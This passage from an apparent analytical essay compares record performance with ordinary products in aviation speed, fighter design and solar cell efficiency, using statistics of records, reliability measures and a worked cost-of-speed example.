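Military speed did not rise at a steady rate either. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses an unchecked Wikipedia list of official records for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955, and then by 129 mph a year until 1965.

The change came with the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet that reached 1,132 mph in March 1956, 310 mph above the previous record of 822 mph. At the earlier pace of 16 mph a year, that gain would have taken 19 years. This assumes the earlier records rose in a straight line. An exponential fitted to the records from 1920 to 1955 grows about 4% a year, which makes the jump worth about eight years. The later rate of 129 mph a year also seems to include the jump itself, since it matches the rise from 822 mph in 1955 to 2,070 mph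 in 1965. Counting from the Fairey's speed gives about 103 mph a year, which is still more than six times the earlier pace.

Airliner speeds rose by about 7 mph a year between 1935 and the mid-1950s, less than half the record's pace. The 707 then added 220 mph in one step, which raised the average for 1935 to 1958 to about 16 mph a year, the same as the record's pace before the Fairey. By 1958, the record was climbing several times faster, and airliners had made their last big gain.

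Moving the record curve forward by 13 years also moves its jumps, so the forecast would have shown airliner speeds jumping in 1969 and reaching 2,070 mph in 1978. The Fairey Delta 2 did contribute something to a faster airliner, because engineers rebuilt one of the two aircraft with a wing like Concorde's and flew it in that form from 1964. But the speed record rose by only 123 mph between 1965 and 1976, and then stopped rising.

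### Fifty-one advances and the time they took

RADCAP also measured lags by following individual inventions. The study began in December 1971, after House and Senate committees asked for a closer look at what the country gained from aeronautical research. Its team picked 51 major advances in American aviation since 1925 and recorded when each was first demonstrated or fully developed, who paid for it, and when military and civil aircraft first used it. The team relied on documents, its own judgement and the memories of people with long experience in the field, and admitted that the selection was subjective. Military money paid for 36 of the 51 advances.

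On average, military aviation first used an advance 3.04 years after it was made, and civil aviation first used it after about 5.2 years. The civil average was longest for advances made in the 1940s, at 8.10 years, and was under four years for those made from 1925 to 1940 and from 1961 to 1972. Engines and airframes generally took longer to adopt than equipment and components because a new engine or wing carried more risk and needed more testing. Users often adopted equipment and components within a year or two. The table shows three well-known cases from the 1940s, with the 707's entry into passenger service added in the last column.

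| Advance | Date of advance | First military use | First civil use | Civil lag in RADCAP | Lag to 707 passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1941 | 1942 | 1954 | 13 years | 17 years |
| Swept wing | 1945 | 1947 | 1954 | 9 years | 13 years |
| Titanium alloys | 1947 | 1952 | 1954 | 7 years | 11 years |

"First use" is defined loosely here and includes prototypes and experimental aircraft. The civil date of 1954 is the first flight of the 707's prototype, which never carried a paying passenger. The military date for the jet engine, 1942, is that of the Bell P-59, an experimental aircraft that was too slow and short-ranged for large-scale production. RADCAP names the P-80 of 1944 as the first operational US military jet. The starting dates also follow American events. The jet engine's starting date is 1941, when an American general saw Whittle's engine in England and the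 US military arranged to have it copied, four years after Whittle first ran one.

The cases are also not independent. The jet engine, the swept wing, titanium and the thrust reverser, which helps a jet slow down after landing, all first reached civil aviation in the same prototype. Four of the ten civil lags used to calculate the 1940s average therefore come from one aeroplane, and they differ only because the four advances started in different years.

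Military aviation didn't always lead, either. The study found that first use of the advances of 1925 to 1940 was about evenly divided between military and civil aircraft. Civil aircraft had retractable landing gear, the autopilot and the streamlined engine cowling first. Lenz's method relied on a pattern that was strongest after the Second World War, so the forecasters of 1962 had less than twenty years of it to work from.

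### Components arrived sooner than speed

The two averages differ by only about two years. A forecaster who took this as the lag between military and civil aviation and applied it to the F-104 would have expected Mach 2 airliners in 1960. That forecast would have been wrong because airliners can adopt a component without reaching the speed it was first built for.

The F-104's engine, the J79, shows the difference most clearly. RADCAP dates it to July 1957 and its civil version to January 1959, a gap of 18 months. By the component measure, this was one of the fastest transfers in aviation, but the civil engine went into the Convair 880, an airliner that cruised at about 600 mph, less than half the F-104's top speed.

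Airlines adopted many advances for reasons that had little to do with speed. The turbofan, a jet engine in which a fan pushes extra air around the core, used less fuel, gave aircraft more range and made less noise. The 707 had it by 1960, a year before the B-52 bomber did.

Among the early advances, the lag depended a good deal on cost. The cowling from the government's aeronautics laboratory raised one test aircraft's speed from 118 to 137 mph, equivalent to adding 83 horsepower, and cooled the engine better. A civil aircraft used it within a year. High-octane fuel also improved performance, and the Army and Navy made 100-octane petrol their standard in 1936, but the airlines kept using cheaper 90-octane fuel until after the war.

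An average over completed cases also leaves out the slowest ones. The list of 51 dates supersonic flight to 1947, when the X-1 flew, and the first supersonic production fighter to 1953. It gives no civil date for supersonic flight or for the delta wing, a triangular wing suited to high speeds, so the civil average excludes the two cases that matter most for forecasting airliner speed. By 1972 supersonic flight had gone 25 years without entering civil use, and the delta wing 27. Including these two cases with the ten completed ones raises the 1940s average from 8.1 years to at least 11.

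The link between bombers and airliners had weakened as well. In the early 1930s Boeing derived its 247 airliner from a bomber, and the 707 drew on the company's work on the B-47 and B-52. Those bombers were large and flew long distances, so much of the engineering carried over. From the mid-1950s the United States started fewer large military aircraft, and RADCAP found that less hardware was being transferred directly to airliners. Military aircraft were still getting faster, but a small fighter that could fly at Mach 2 for a few minutes offered much less engineering that airliner designers could use than a bomber the size of an airliner. Hetman's condition required technology to transfer from military aircraft to airliners. A chart of top speeds would not show that this transfer had declined, since a fighter and a bomber count equally if they fly at the same speed.

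### Supersonic expectations

The forecast of fast airliners looked plausible in 1962. A month before Lenz's report, the same Air Force division published *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* (1962), in which Goodmanson and Romberg of Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-distance traffic. They thought aircraft makers might soon switch from aluminium to steel, which keeps its strength better at the temperatures of sustained supersonic flight. Boeing was well placed to judge, although it also hoped to build a supersonic airliner.

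Robert Cockburn, who worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, Britain's government centre for aviation research, took a more careful view in *A New Phase in Aviation?* (1968). He observed that military and civil speeds had doubled every decade for more than fifty years, but warned that the causes of this growth had changed and that forecasters needed "a new basis for prediction". His doubling rate overstates the growth in airliner speed. Airliners got 2.9 times faster between 1935 and 1958, when doubling every decade would have made them nearly five times faster.

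Cockburn expected aircraft to settle into separate speed ranges, and thought their economic productivity would decide how people used them. By his analysis, transport efficiency stayed roughly constant above high subsonic speeds, with the best results around Mach 0.8 and Mach 3. He correctly predicted that subsonic aircraft would remain the mainstay of aviation for many years and that nobody would need hypersonic aircraft (those that fly at more than about Mach 5) any time soon. He wrongly predicted growing demand for supersonic airliners on the longer international routes. His warning was about the forecasting method, and he still shared much of the optimism it had produced.

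RADCAP's team had even more reason for caution when it updated Lenz's chart in March 1972, because Congress had already ended funding for the American supersonic airliner. The team split the transport line into subsonic and supersonic branches. The text explains that higher speed had become harder and more expensive for transports to achieve, and that it was less important for them than for combat aircraft. But it then says that with the arrival of the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, another "step change" in the relationship "appears at hand".

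Airliner speed did jump, but for very few people. The Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights over about seven months in 1977 and 1978. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 mph from 1976 until it retired in 2003, but British Airways and Air France together flew only 14 of them.

The accuracy of the lead-lag forecast depends on which aircraft is used to check it. Concorde reached Mach 2 in airline service in 1976, 18 years after the F-104 did so in the Air Force. The forecast with a constant lag, 1971, was five years early, and the one with a growing lag, 1977, was a year late. Both were reasonable forecasts of first operational use, which is impressive for a method based on two dates and a subtraction, though a single case with a choice of two lags is a weak test.

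But Lenz's lower line was meant to represent transport aircraft in general, and it failed as a forecast of what most passengers would fly in. No Mach 3 airliner appeared in 1979 or 1987. After 2003 the fastest airliners in service were subsonic again, because airlines had found that too few passengers would pay what the extra speed cost. Airliners still cruise at around 550 mph in 2026, a speed American fighters reached in 1945.

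In *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, Murthy and Staib (1984) evaluated eight models of maximum speed. Having so many candidates for such a well-documented series suggests that the data had not settled which curve to use. By then the official record had stood for eight years. Even a perfect model of maximum speed would have been of little use to an airline, because it would forecast only the fastest aircraft. *Forecasting airplane technologies*, a later comparison of methods, cautions that commercial aircraft are difficult to forecast, particularly compared with military ones, partly because so many outside factors affect them.

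## Why the best result can rise while ordinary performance does not

After 1958 the air speed record kept rising while airliner speeds did not. Chance can produce a gap like this, because a record is the best of many attempts and tends to rise as more attempts are made. Unreliability can also produce one, since a machine that works once may fail the next nine times. Buyers may also not want the extra performance at its price. Price mattered most for airliners, but any of these causes alone can separate a record from ordinary performance.

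### More attempts, better records

Suppose pilots fly the same type of aircraft over the same course many times. Wind, temperature and the state of the engines make their speeds vary around an average of 600 mph, with a standard deviation of 20 mph. If the speeds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two-thirds of the runs fall between 580 and 620 mph. The aircraft never improves, but the expected speed of the fastest run rises with the number of runs.

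| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 600 mph |
| 10 | 1.54 | 631 mph |
| 100 | 2.51 | 650 mph |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 665 mph |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 697 mph |

The middle column comes from the formula

E = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of results below x. The integrand combines the chance that one particular run comes in at x with the chance that the other n − 1 runs are slower, and the factor n allows for any of the runs being the fastest. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists the values for up to 200 draws. For larger numbers one can halve the expected gap between the best and worst results, for which Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives short computer code.

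The gain from extra runs shrinks quickly. The first ten runs add 31 mph, the next 90 add 19, and the 900 after that add 15. Gwern also gives a simple upper bound for n attempts, √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which grows so slowly that no realistic number of attempts could turn a 600 mph aircraft into a 1,000 mph one. Selection might account for part of the roughly 90 mph between the SR-71's usual top speed and its official record, but the roughly fivefold rise in the record between 1935 and 1976 required better aircraft.

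### How many records chance produces

Of n results drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in n tries:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

The expected number of records, counting the first result as one, is about 2.9 in ten tries, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that the formula holds for any shape of distribution, as long as the results are independent and conditions stay the same. It can therefore be used to test whether conditions did stay the same. In 100 tries, the number of records has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so eight records would be unremarkable, but fifteen would be strong evidence that something had changed.

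It is also very hard to predict when a chance record will be broken. If the current record came on the 50th try, it has a 50% chance of still standing after the 100th try and a 10% chance after the 500th. The expected wait for the next record is infinite because long waits don't become unlikely fast enough, as their length grows, to keep the average finite.

A steady flow of records can come from a growing number of attempts as well as from progress. Krug describes a model that the statistician Mark Yang devised for the Olympic Games. If the number of competitors grows by a factor a from one Games to the next, the chance of a new record in a given event settles at (a − 1)/a. When the number doubles each time, half of the Games bring a record in that event, even though the average competitor does not improve. Yang estimated that the pool of Olympic athletes grew by about 8% between Games,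 which would produce a record in a given event at only one Games in 13 or 14. Athletes broke Olympic records far more often than that, so a larger pool couldn't be the whole explanation.

The alternative is that the competitors really improve. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied results that vary at random around an average that rises by a fixed amount c each year. The chance of a record settles at a constant level here too. For the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in the study of extremes, this level is 1 − e^(−c/b), where b measures the width of the curve.

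More attempts and a better average can raise the yearly best in exactly the same way. The best of N draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale b behaves like a single draw with b ln N added. Doubling the number of attempts every year therefore raises the yearly best by an average of 0.69b a year, with the same random scatter as if the number of attempts stayed fixed and the average result rose by 0.69b a year. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a chart of yearly bests, however many years it covered.

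To distinguish real improvement from the effect of more attempts, a forecaster needs either the number of attempts or the results of ordinary ones. Without improvement, the chance of a record in a given year equals that year's attempts divided by all attempts so far, so a forecaster with the counts can check whether records came more often than this. Ordinary results are more direct evidence because they show whether the average changed.

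*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) reviews a study in which Gembris and colleagues used ordinary athletics results to estimate the average and spread of performances in each event. They then compared the actual records with those that random draws from an unchanging distribution would have produced. The records improved faster than constant ability would predict in only some events, but a chart of world records would have shown improvement in the others too.

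*On the Records* (2017), by postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, found that records improve much faster in technology than in sports and games, and that improvement in technology tends to accelerate. Luck and extra attempts probably explain little of that improvement.

A technology's record also depends on the variety of machines built. Krug shows that records become more frequent if the spread of results grows, even when the average doesn't move. For normally distributed results whose spread grows as a power of time, the number of records in n results grows as (ln n)² instead of ln n. Something similar happened in aviation, where governments paid for specialised machines such as racing seaplanes and the Blackbird. Airliners got faster too, but the gap between them and the record widened.

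### Once in ten tries, or ten times out of ten

Failed attempts leave no trace on a record curve. Let p be the chance of success on one try, and suppose that the tries are independent. Then in k tries

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

With p = 0.5 and k = 10, the chances of ten straight failures and ten straight successes are each 1 in 1,024. The machine will almost certainly succeed at least once and fail at least once.

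| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in 10 | 10 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90.4% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.0% |

A team that wants an even chance of at least one success in ten tries needs a machine that works 6.7% of the time, but a user who wants to be 99% sure of ten successes in a row needs one that works 99.9% of the time. Most of the engineering work may go into getting from the first success rate to the second, and none of that work need raise the record. For example, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% barely changes the chance of at least one success in ten tries, but it makes ten successes in a row about 350 times as likely.

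The Blackbird's record flight needed two timed runs of about 25 seconds each. An airliner may make 1,000 flights a year. If each flight has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a serious fault, the chance of a year without one is 37%.

Testers of AI systems use the same two measures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines them as pass@k, success in at least one of k tries, and pass^k, success in all k. The gap between them can be wide. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of business tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 17.60% of them all 20 times.

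Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success. Suppose a machine always works in good weather and never in bad weather, and that half of all days are good. Its average success rate is still 50%. But if all ten tries fall on the same day, the chance of at least one success is 50%, and so is the chance of ten successes. A large gap between the two measures therefore indicates that each try's success depends partly on luck. When the gap is small and the average is still low, the machine probably can't cope with certain conditions, and trying again in them won't help.

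Small numbers of tries also limit what failures can prove. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of tries with no successes doesn't mean the true chance of success is zero. A machine with a 26% success rate would fail ten tries in a row about 5% of the time.

Engineers usually learn how to make a machine reliable after it enters use. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978), a study for NASA, describes how this happened with jet engines. At first the authorities required complete overhauls at fixed intervals based on experience with piston engines, and let airlines lengthen the intervals by only 200 hours at a time. Jet engines turned out to be much more durable than anyone had assumed, and airlines eventually replaced fixed overhauls with repairs when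 inspections showed a need. Some checks on the Boeing 707 went from daily to weekly.

Maintenance costs for the JT3D, the turbofan on later 707s, rose unexpectedly in the first year because parts wore too quickly at high temperatures. After a decade in service, they had fallen to about 30% of their initial level. Airlines learned this over many thousands of hours of flying, far more than any record attempt provides.

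### The speed a traveller would choose

Even a perfectly reliable fast aircraft may be faster than its users want. Let c(v) be the cost of carrying one passenger on a trip at speed v. Let w be the value of an hour of the passenger's time, d the distance, and g the hours spent on the ground getting to, through and from airports. The full cost of the trip, including time, is

c(v) + w(d/v + g)

Faster flight raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where one more mile per hour costs exactly as much as the time it saves is worth:

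c′(v) = wd/v²

The right-hand side falls quickly as speed rises. On a 3,500-mile flight, roughly the distance from London to New York, flying 1 mph faster saves 42 seconds at 550 mph but only seven at 1,350 mph. The time on the ground, g, drops out of the condition because flying faster doesn't change it.

The left-hand side depends on how much more it costs to fly faster. In 1950 the engineers Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán published a chart that addresses this for vehicles of all kinds, from ships to aircraft. Its horizontal axis is speed, v. Its vertical axis is specific resistance,

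ε = P/(Wv)

where P is the power the vehicle uses and W is its weight. Specific resistance is the force needed to keep the vehicle moving, as a fraction of its weight, so it also measures the energy needed to carry a ton for a mile. For an aircraft in level flight it is roughly drag divided by lift.

Each kind of vehicle covers a region of the chart because vehicles can waste different amounts of power, but none can use less than a certain minimum. Gabrielli and von Kármán found that even the best single vehicles stayed above a common limit, ε = Av, where ε is specific resistance, v is speed and A is a constant. A vehicle that doubles its speed while staying on this limit needs twice as much energy per ton-mile and four times as much power. Later engineers lowered the limit, but higher speed still meant higher specific resistance. The 747's lift was about 17 times its drag, and Concorde's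 was about seven times its drag at Mach 2, so Concorde had about 2.4 times the specific resistance at about 2.5 times the speed.

The chart understates the energy needed to carry passengers, because W is the weight of the whole vehicle, including fuel. Fuel made up about half of Concorde's take-off weight, and the plane had only about 100 seats.

### One flight worked through

The limit suggests a simple cost curve for the 3,500-mile flight, with one part fixed and the other proportional to speed. Suppose that carrying a passenger costs $100 plus 40 cents for every mile per hour of speed, that the passenger values time at $35 an hour, and that ground time is three hours. These figures are invented, chosen to put the best speed near that of a real airliner.

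| Speed | Cost of carriage | Total time | Value of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 mph (late piston airliner) | $232 | 13.6 hours | $476 | $708 |
| 550 mph (Boeing 707) | $320 | 9.4 hours | $328 | $648 |
| 1,350 mph (Concorde) | $640 | 5.6 hours | $196 | $836 |
| 2,193 mph (SR-71 record) | $977 | 4.6 hours | $161 | $1,138 |

The optimum is 553 mph, where flying 1 mph faster costs 40 cents and saves about 40 cents' worth of time. Flying at 1,350 mph instead of 550 would save 3.8 hours and cost $320 more, or $85 for each hour saved. A passenger who valued time at more than that would prefer the faster aircraft if those were the only two choices. For 1,350 mph to be the optimal speed, an hour would have to be worth $208, about six times the original figure. With this cost curve, the optimal speed rises with the square root of the value of time, so the value of time must quadruple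 for the optimal speed to double.

Time spent on the ground limits how much a faster aircraft can shorten a trip. Concorde is about two and a half times as fast as the 707, but it cuts this journey by only 40%. On a 500-mile trip with the same ground time, it would cut the journey by 14%. Cutting an hour at the airports would save the long-distance passenger as much time as raising the cruising speed from 550 to 653 mph.

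The example understates the cost of flying fast, because real drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. The cost curve is therefore steep there, and more than one speed can satisfy the condition for an optimum. An airline would then have to compare the totals at those speeds, as in the table.

A speed record does not show what c(v) is at 550 mph or how steeply it rises there. If the Blackbird had flown twice as fast in 1976, the best choice for this passenger would have been the same.

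Progress at the top does raise ordinary performance, though, while the optimum is still out of reach. If no airliner can exceed 330 mph and the optimum is 553, users want more speed, and faster military engines soon find civil buyers. Once airliners can reach 553 mph, further records don't affect how fast they fly. The invented figures can't prove that this happened in aviation, but it would explain why airliners followed military aircraft up to jet speed in 1958 and then stopped getting faster.

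The same reasoning applies to advances unrelated to speed. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the public is "not prepared to pay unlimited amounts" for technical advances, and that airlines adopted innovations only when these cut costs or brought some other benefit the airlines wanted. They cite a list of 550 technical advances, of which civil aviation had applied only 312 by 1969. Uptake was lowest in aerodynamics, at 46%, and highest in aviation electronics, at 84%. Some of the 238 unused advances were simply new, and 146 dated from 1956 or later. But 24 were from before 1945 and were still unused about a quarter of a century later.

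Military buyers accepted less efficient engines than airlines did because they cared less about running costs. The J35, an early military jet engine, burned about 1.075 pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust. The first jet engines that airlines could run at a profit burned about 0.9, and airline engines of the 1970s burned about 0.6.

### Speed times seats

If fuel or maintenance becomes cheaper by the same amount at every speed, c(v) falls but its slope stays the same. The best speed doesn't change, so a speed curve would show no progress even though every trip costs less.

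Rosenberg and colleagues therefore multiply an aircraft's cruising speed by its number of seats, which gives the seat-miles it can produce in an hour. They consider this figure alongside the direct operating cost per seat-mile. Their cruising speeds are slightly higher than Loftin's, and their costs are in US cents at 1954 prices.

| Aircraft | Year | Cruising speed | Seats × speed | Cost per seat-mile |
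|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 180 mph | 3,700 | 4.78 cents |
| Boeing 307 | 1940 | 200 mph | 9,400 | 3.23 cents |
| De Havilland Comet | 1952 | 490 mph | 21,500 | 4.23 cents |
| Boeing 707 | 1959 | 580 mph | 73,000 | 1.72 cents |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 590 mph | 218,000 | 0.715 cents |

The Comet stands out on a speed curve because it was almost two and a half times as fast as the Boeing 307. But it cost about 30% more per seat-mile, and Rosenberg and colleagues call it a false start. The 707 was only 90 mph faster than the Comet, yet it produced more than three times as many seat-miles an hour at less than half the cost per seat-mile.

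The 747 was only 10 mph faster than the 707, so the change barely shows on a speed curve, but seats times speed tripled. By then the 707's cost per seat-mile had fallen to 1.015 cents, and the 747 cut that by another 30%.

Much of the progress came from stretching, in which the manufacturer lengthens an existing fuselage and adds seats once better engines can lift the extra weight. Douglas stretched its DC-8 jet from 123 seats to as many as 251. Speed did not change importantly, but seats times speed rose from 62,500 to 130,000, and energy use per seat-mile fell by more than half. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that stretching is economically vital but not very interesting technologically.

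Seats times speed can mislead too. Between 1959 and 1964 the figure for newly introduced jets fell from 73,000 to 60,500, because manufacturers brought out smaller aircraft for shorter routes. Costs per seat-mile fell as well, and more towns got jet services, so it would be odd to call this a decline. The measure also counts empty seats and leaves out range, comfort, noise and safety.

### Trade-offs between speed and everything else

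Considering a second characteristic alongside speed helps, but aircraft have dozens. A designer can usually get more of one by accepting less of another, for example by giving up some speed to carry more weight. A trade-off surface shows all the combinations designers could achieve at a given date. Technical progress moves the surface outwards, even when the maximum for any one characteristic does not change.

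One way to estimate such a surface is to fit an equation to real products. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, did this for fighter jets, using four characteristics that the forecaster Joseph Martino had chosen for an earlier study. From aircraft that first flew before 1960 they obtained

year of first flight = 1937.4 + 6.89M + 4.03F + 0.00269P + 0.342R

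where M is the maximum Mach number, F the average number of flying hours between failures, P the payload in pounds, and R the range in miles of missiles that can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. An extra Mach number makes an aircraft look 6.9 years more advanced, and an extra hour between failures makes it look 4.0 years more advanced. On this surface, designers at any one date could have exchanged one Mach number for about 1.7 hours between failures.

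The equation describes typical products, with some aircraft ahead of the surface and some behind. A frontier method uses only the best combinations. For each new aircraft, a computer finds the weighted mix of earlier aircraft that most closely matches it on all four measures. Inman and colleagues started with the F-80 of 1944 and added later fighters one at a time. Whenever a new aircraft went beyond the frontier, they converted the gain into a yearly rate. If an aircraft was 21% beyond the frontier after two years, for instance, the rate would be 10% a year. Their forecasts imply an average of about 6.9% a year.

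For a later aircraft the forecast is

year = t₀ + ln(1/s)/ln(1.069)

where s is the share of its performance that the best mix from before 1960 could match, and t₀ is the average date of the aircraft in that mix. For the F-15, s was 0.30 and t₀ was 1956. Growth of 6.9% a year takes 18 years to make up the difference, so the forecast was 1974. The F-15 first flew in 1972.

| Fighter | Actual first flight | Frontier forecast | Equation forecast |
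|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 | 1959.3 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 | 1962.6 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 | 1976.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 | 1967.6 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 | 1967.8 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 | 1971.8 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 | 1975.1 |

The frontier method missed by 3.7 years on average and the equation by 6.4. That is respectable for forecasts that reach up to 22 years ahead from 16 years of data. Inman and colleagues give different significance levels for the comparison in their text and their table. For the average size of the errors, they report 7% in the text and 0.85% in the table. Recalculating from the seven forecasts gives the table's figure, but seven aircraft is still a small test.

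The F-18's top speed was about Mach 1.8, lower than that of the F-104 of 1958, so on a speed curve it looks like a step back of twenty years. Because the frontier method also accounted for reliability, payload and missiles, it dated the F-18 to 1976, less than two years before its first flight.

The F-5E appeared five years earlier than the equation forecast and seven years earlier than the frontier forecast. Its designers had achieved good figures on the four chosen measures by sacrificing range, which at 120 miles was the shortest of any aircraft in the study. Range wasn't among the four measures, so the forecasts didn't account for this tradeoff. They also left out stealth, which Inman and colleagues say a forecaster would probably need to add for fighters after 1982.

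Frontier methods also keep some of the weaknesses of record curves. An aircraft that beats all others on one measure is on the frontier, however poor it is on the rest, so one highly specialised machine can still set the standard. The forecaster in this test already knew the specifications of the later fighters and had to predict only when they would fly. The method does not indicate which combination of speed, payload and reliability the customer will ask for.

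The data also don't include price or whether anyone bought the aircraft. The F-20 counts the same as the F-16, even though Northrop built three F-20s and sold none, while air forces around the world ordered thousands of F-16s.

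## How far ordinary products followed records in solar cells, trains and driverless cars

In 2003 the best silicon solar cell converted 25% of sunlight into electricity, while the median panel installed on American homes converted 13%. By June 2026 the best cell had reached 28.1% and the best panel on sale 25%. Solar panels have nearly caught up with record cells. Trains, like airliners, remain well short of their records, and driverless cars took far longer than their makers expected. The ratio of record to product and the time lag between them are useful for comparing all three, as they were for aircraft.

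### Solar panels

A solar cell is a thin slice of semiconductor, and a module, or panel, is a sheet of connected cells behind glass. Efficiency is the electrical power output divided by the power of the light that hits the cell or panel. Under the standard test light of 1,000 watts per square metre, a 22% efficient panel produces 220 watts per square metre.

Solar cell records are more trustworthy than the train speeds of 1905. A group led by Martin Green of the University of New South Wales in Sydney has published a list of them twice a year since 1993. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) requires an independent measurement by a recognised test centre and includes a margin of error. For the best silicon cells, this margin is about 0.4 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between some successive records.

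Figures for ordinary panels on American homes come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025). *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives a typical worldwide figure for 2012. ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap from the German engineering association VDMA, gives the average for TOPCon, the most common cell design of 2025. The last figure in the table is for the best panels on the market and comes from TaiyangNews' *Back-Contact Modules Break the 25% Barrier as Solar’s Efficiency Race Accelerates* (2026).

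| Year | Record silicon cell | Panel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 25.0% | 13.0% (median, US homes) | 1.92 |
| 2012 | 25.0% | 15.2% (typical, worldwide) | 1.64 |
| 2024 | 27.4% | 20.9% (median, US homes) | 1.31 |
| 2025 | 27.8% | 23.5% (average TOPCon in mass production) | 1.18 |
| June 2026 | 28.1% | 25% (best on sale) | 1.12 |

The changing definition of "panel" flatters the last row. With the TOPCon average instead of the best panel, the ratio for 2026 would be 1.20. But the two rows for American homes use the same measure, and there the ratio fell from 1.92 to 1.31 in 21 years. (Lawrence Berkeley takes its efficiencies from manufacturers' data sheets, so they describe a panel under test light and not on a hot, dusty roof.)

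Panels caught up partly because the record had little room to rise. Conventional silicon cells cannot exceed 29.4% efficiency, a physical limit quoted by Semiconductor Today. The record rose by only 3.1 points between 1999 and 2026, and the first 0.3 points of the gains reported over that period came from a revision of the international measuring standard. *Magic solar milestone reached* (2008) reports that this revision raised the measured efficiency of UNSW's existing best cell from 24.7% to 25% in 2008. The table uses the revised figure throughout.

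Progress in products was uneven too. The record efficiency rose from 26.8% in November 2022 (pv magazine, 2022) to 27.4% two years later (pv magazine, *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, 2024), but the median panel on American homes did not improve over the same period. Over a longer period, commercial silicon panels worldwide improved from about 17% to just under 25% in the ten years to 2026, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026).

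The lag in years looks much worse than the ratio. Green's group made the first 20% cell in 1985 (UNSW, 2015), and the American company SunPower was selling 20% panels by about 2011, some 26 years later. The 25% cell dates from March 1999 and the 25% panel from June 2026, a lag of 27 years. Both figures are for the best panel on sale, and the lag was longer for the median American home.

Although the two lags are similar, predicting 28.1% panels in 2053 by adding 27 years to the date of the latest record would be a weak forecast. When a record curve is nearly flat, a small gap in performance means a long gap in time, so a small improvement in products can remove many years of lag at once. The companies behind ITRPV expect one type of silicon panel to average 26.3% in 2036. Cells first reached that level in 2016, so the lag would be 20 years even for the average panel of that type.

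### From a small cell to a full panel

A solar panel is less efficient than its cells. The frame, the edges and the gaps between cells take up area but produce no power, the glass and the layers under it reflect and absorb some light, and the wires connecting the cells have electrical resistance. *Unified methodology for determining CTM ratios* (2014) calculates panel power from cell power using separate terms for these effects (CTM stands for cell-to-module). There are also small gains, because some light that lands between the cells bounces back onto them. An article in PV Tech recommends that designers increase these gains as well as reduce the losses.

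If 4% of a panel's area is inactive, the panel loses 4% of its efficiency before any other loss, so a 25% cell becomes a 24% panel. The total loss can also be small. The best figures of 2026 come from the Chinese manufacturer Longi, which made both the 28.1% cell and a record 26.4% panel. The panel keeps 94% of the cell's efficiency, although its area of 1.9 m² is about 136 times the cell's 140 cm².

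The measuring rules also raise record figures slightly. For both of these results, the testers masked the cell's edges, which excluded its weakest part from the calculation. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), the best cell measured without a mask reached 27.8%. Green considers the unmasked figure more sensible for comparing silicon cells that handle their edges differently.

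Making the same cell larger and cheaper took far more work than putting it behind glass. UNSW's 25.0%-efficient cell of 1999 measured 4 cm² and used a design called PERC, which adds a thin layer at the back of the cell to reduce losses. In December 2024 the best large PERC cell, a 441 cm² one made by Trina Solar, reached 24.1%. After almost 26 years, manufacturers had not quite matched the small cell's efficiency at commercial size, although the margins of error nearly overlap.

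PERC panels averaged 21.7% efficiency in 2025, and ITRPV expects them to level off at 22.1%. They are also disappearing from the market, with a share of about 14% in 2025. The panels that reached 25% have all their electrical contacts on the back, where they don't block the light. The 1999 record was therefore a rough guide for forecasters to what silicon could do, but no commercial panel using the design that set it has reached that efficiency.

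The gap between record cells and record panels is much wider for perovskites, a newer family of cell materials. A perovskite cell of 0.05 cm², the smallest area the tables accept, reached 28.0% efficiency in 2026, nearly the same as the silicon record. The best large perovskite panel in the same edition, at 0.72 m², reached 19.3%. The cell's efficiency was 1.45 times the panel's, against 1.06 times for Longi's cell and panel, and both comparisons are between records. A chart of cell records would show perovskites and silicon nearly level, even though almost every solar panel in the world uses silicon and hardly any use perovskites.

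### Why cost fell faster than efficiency rose

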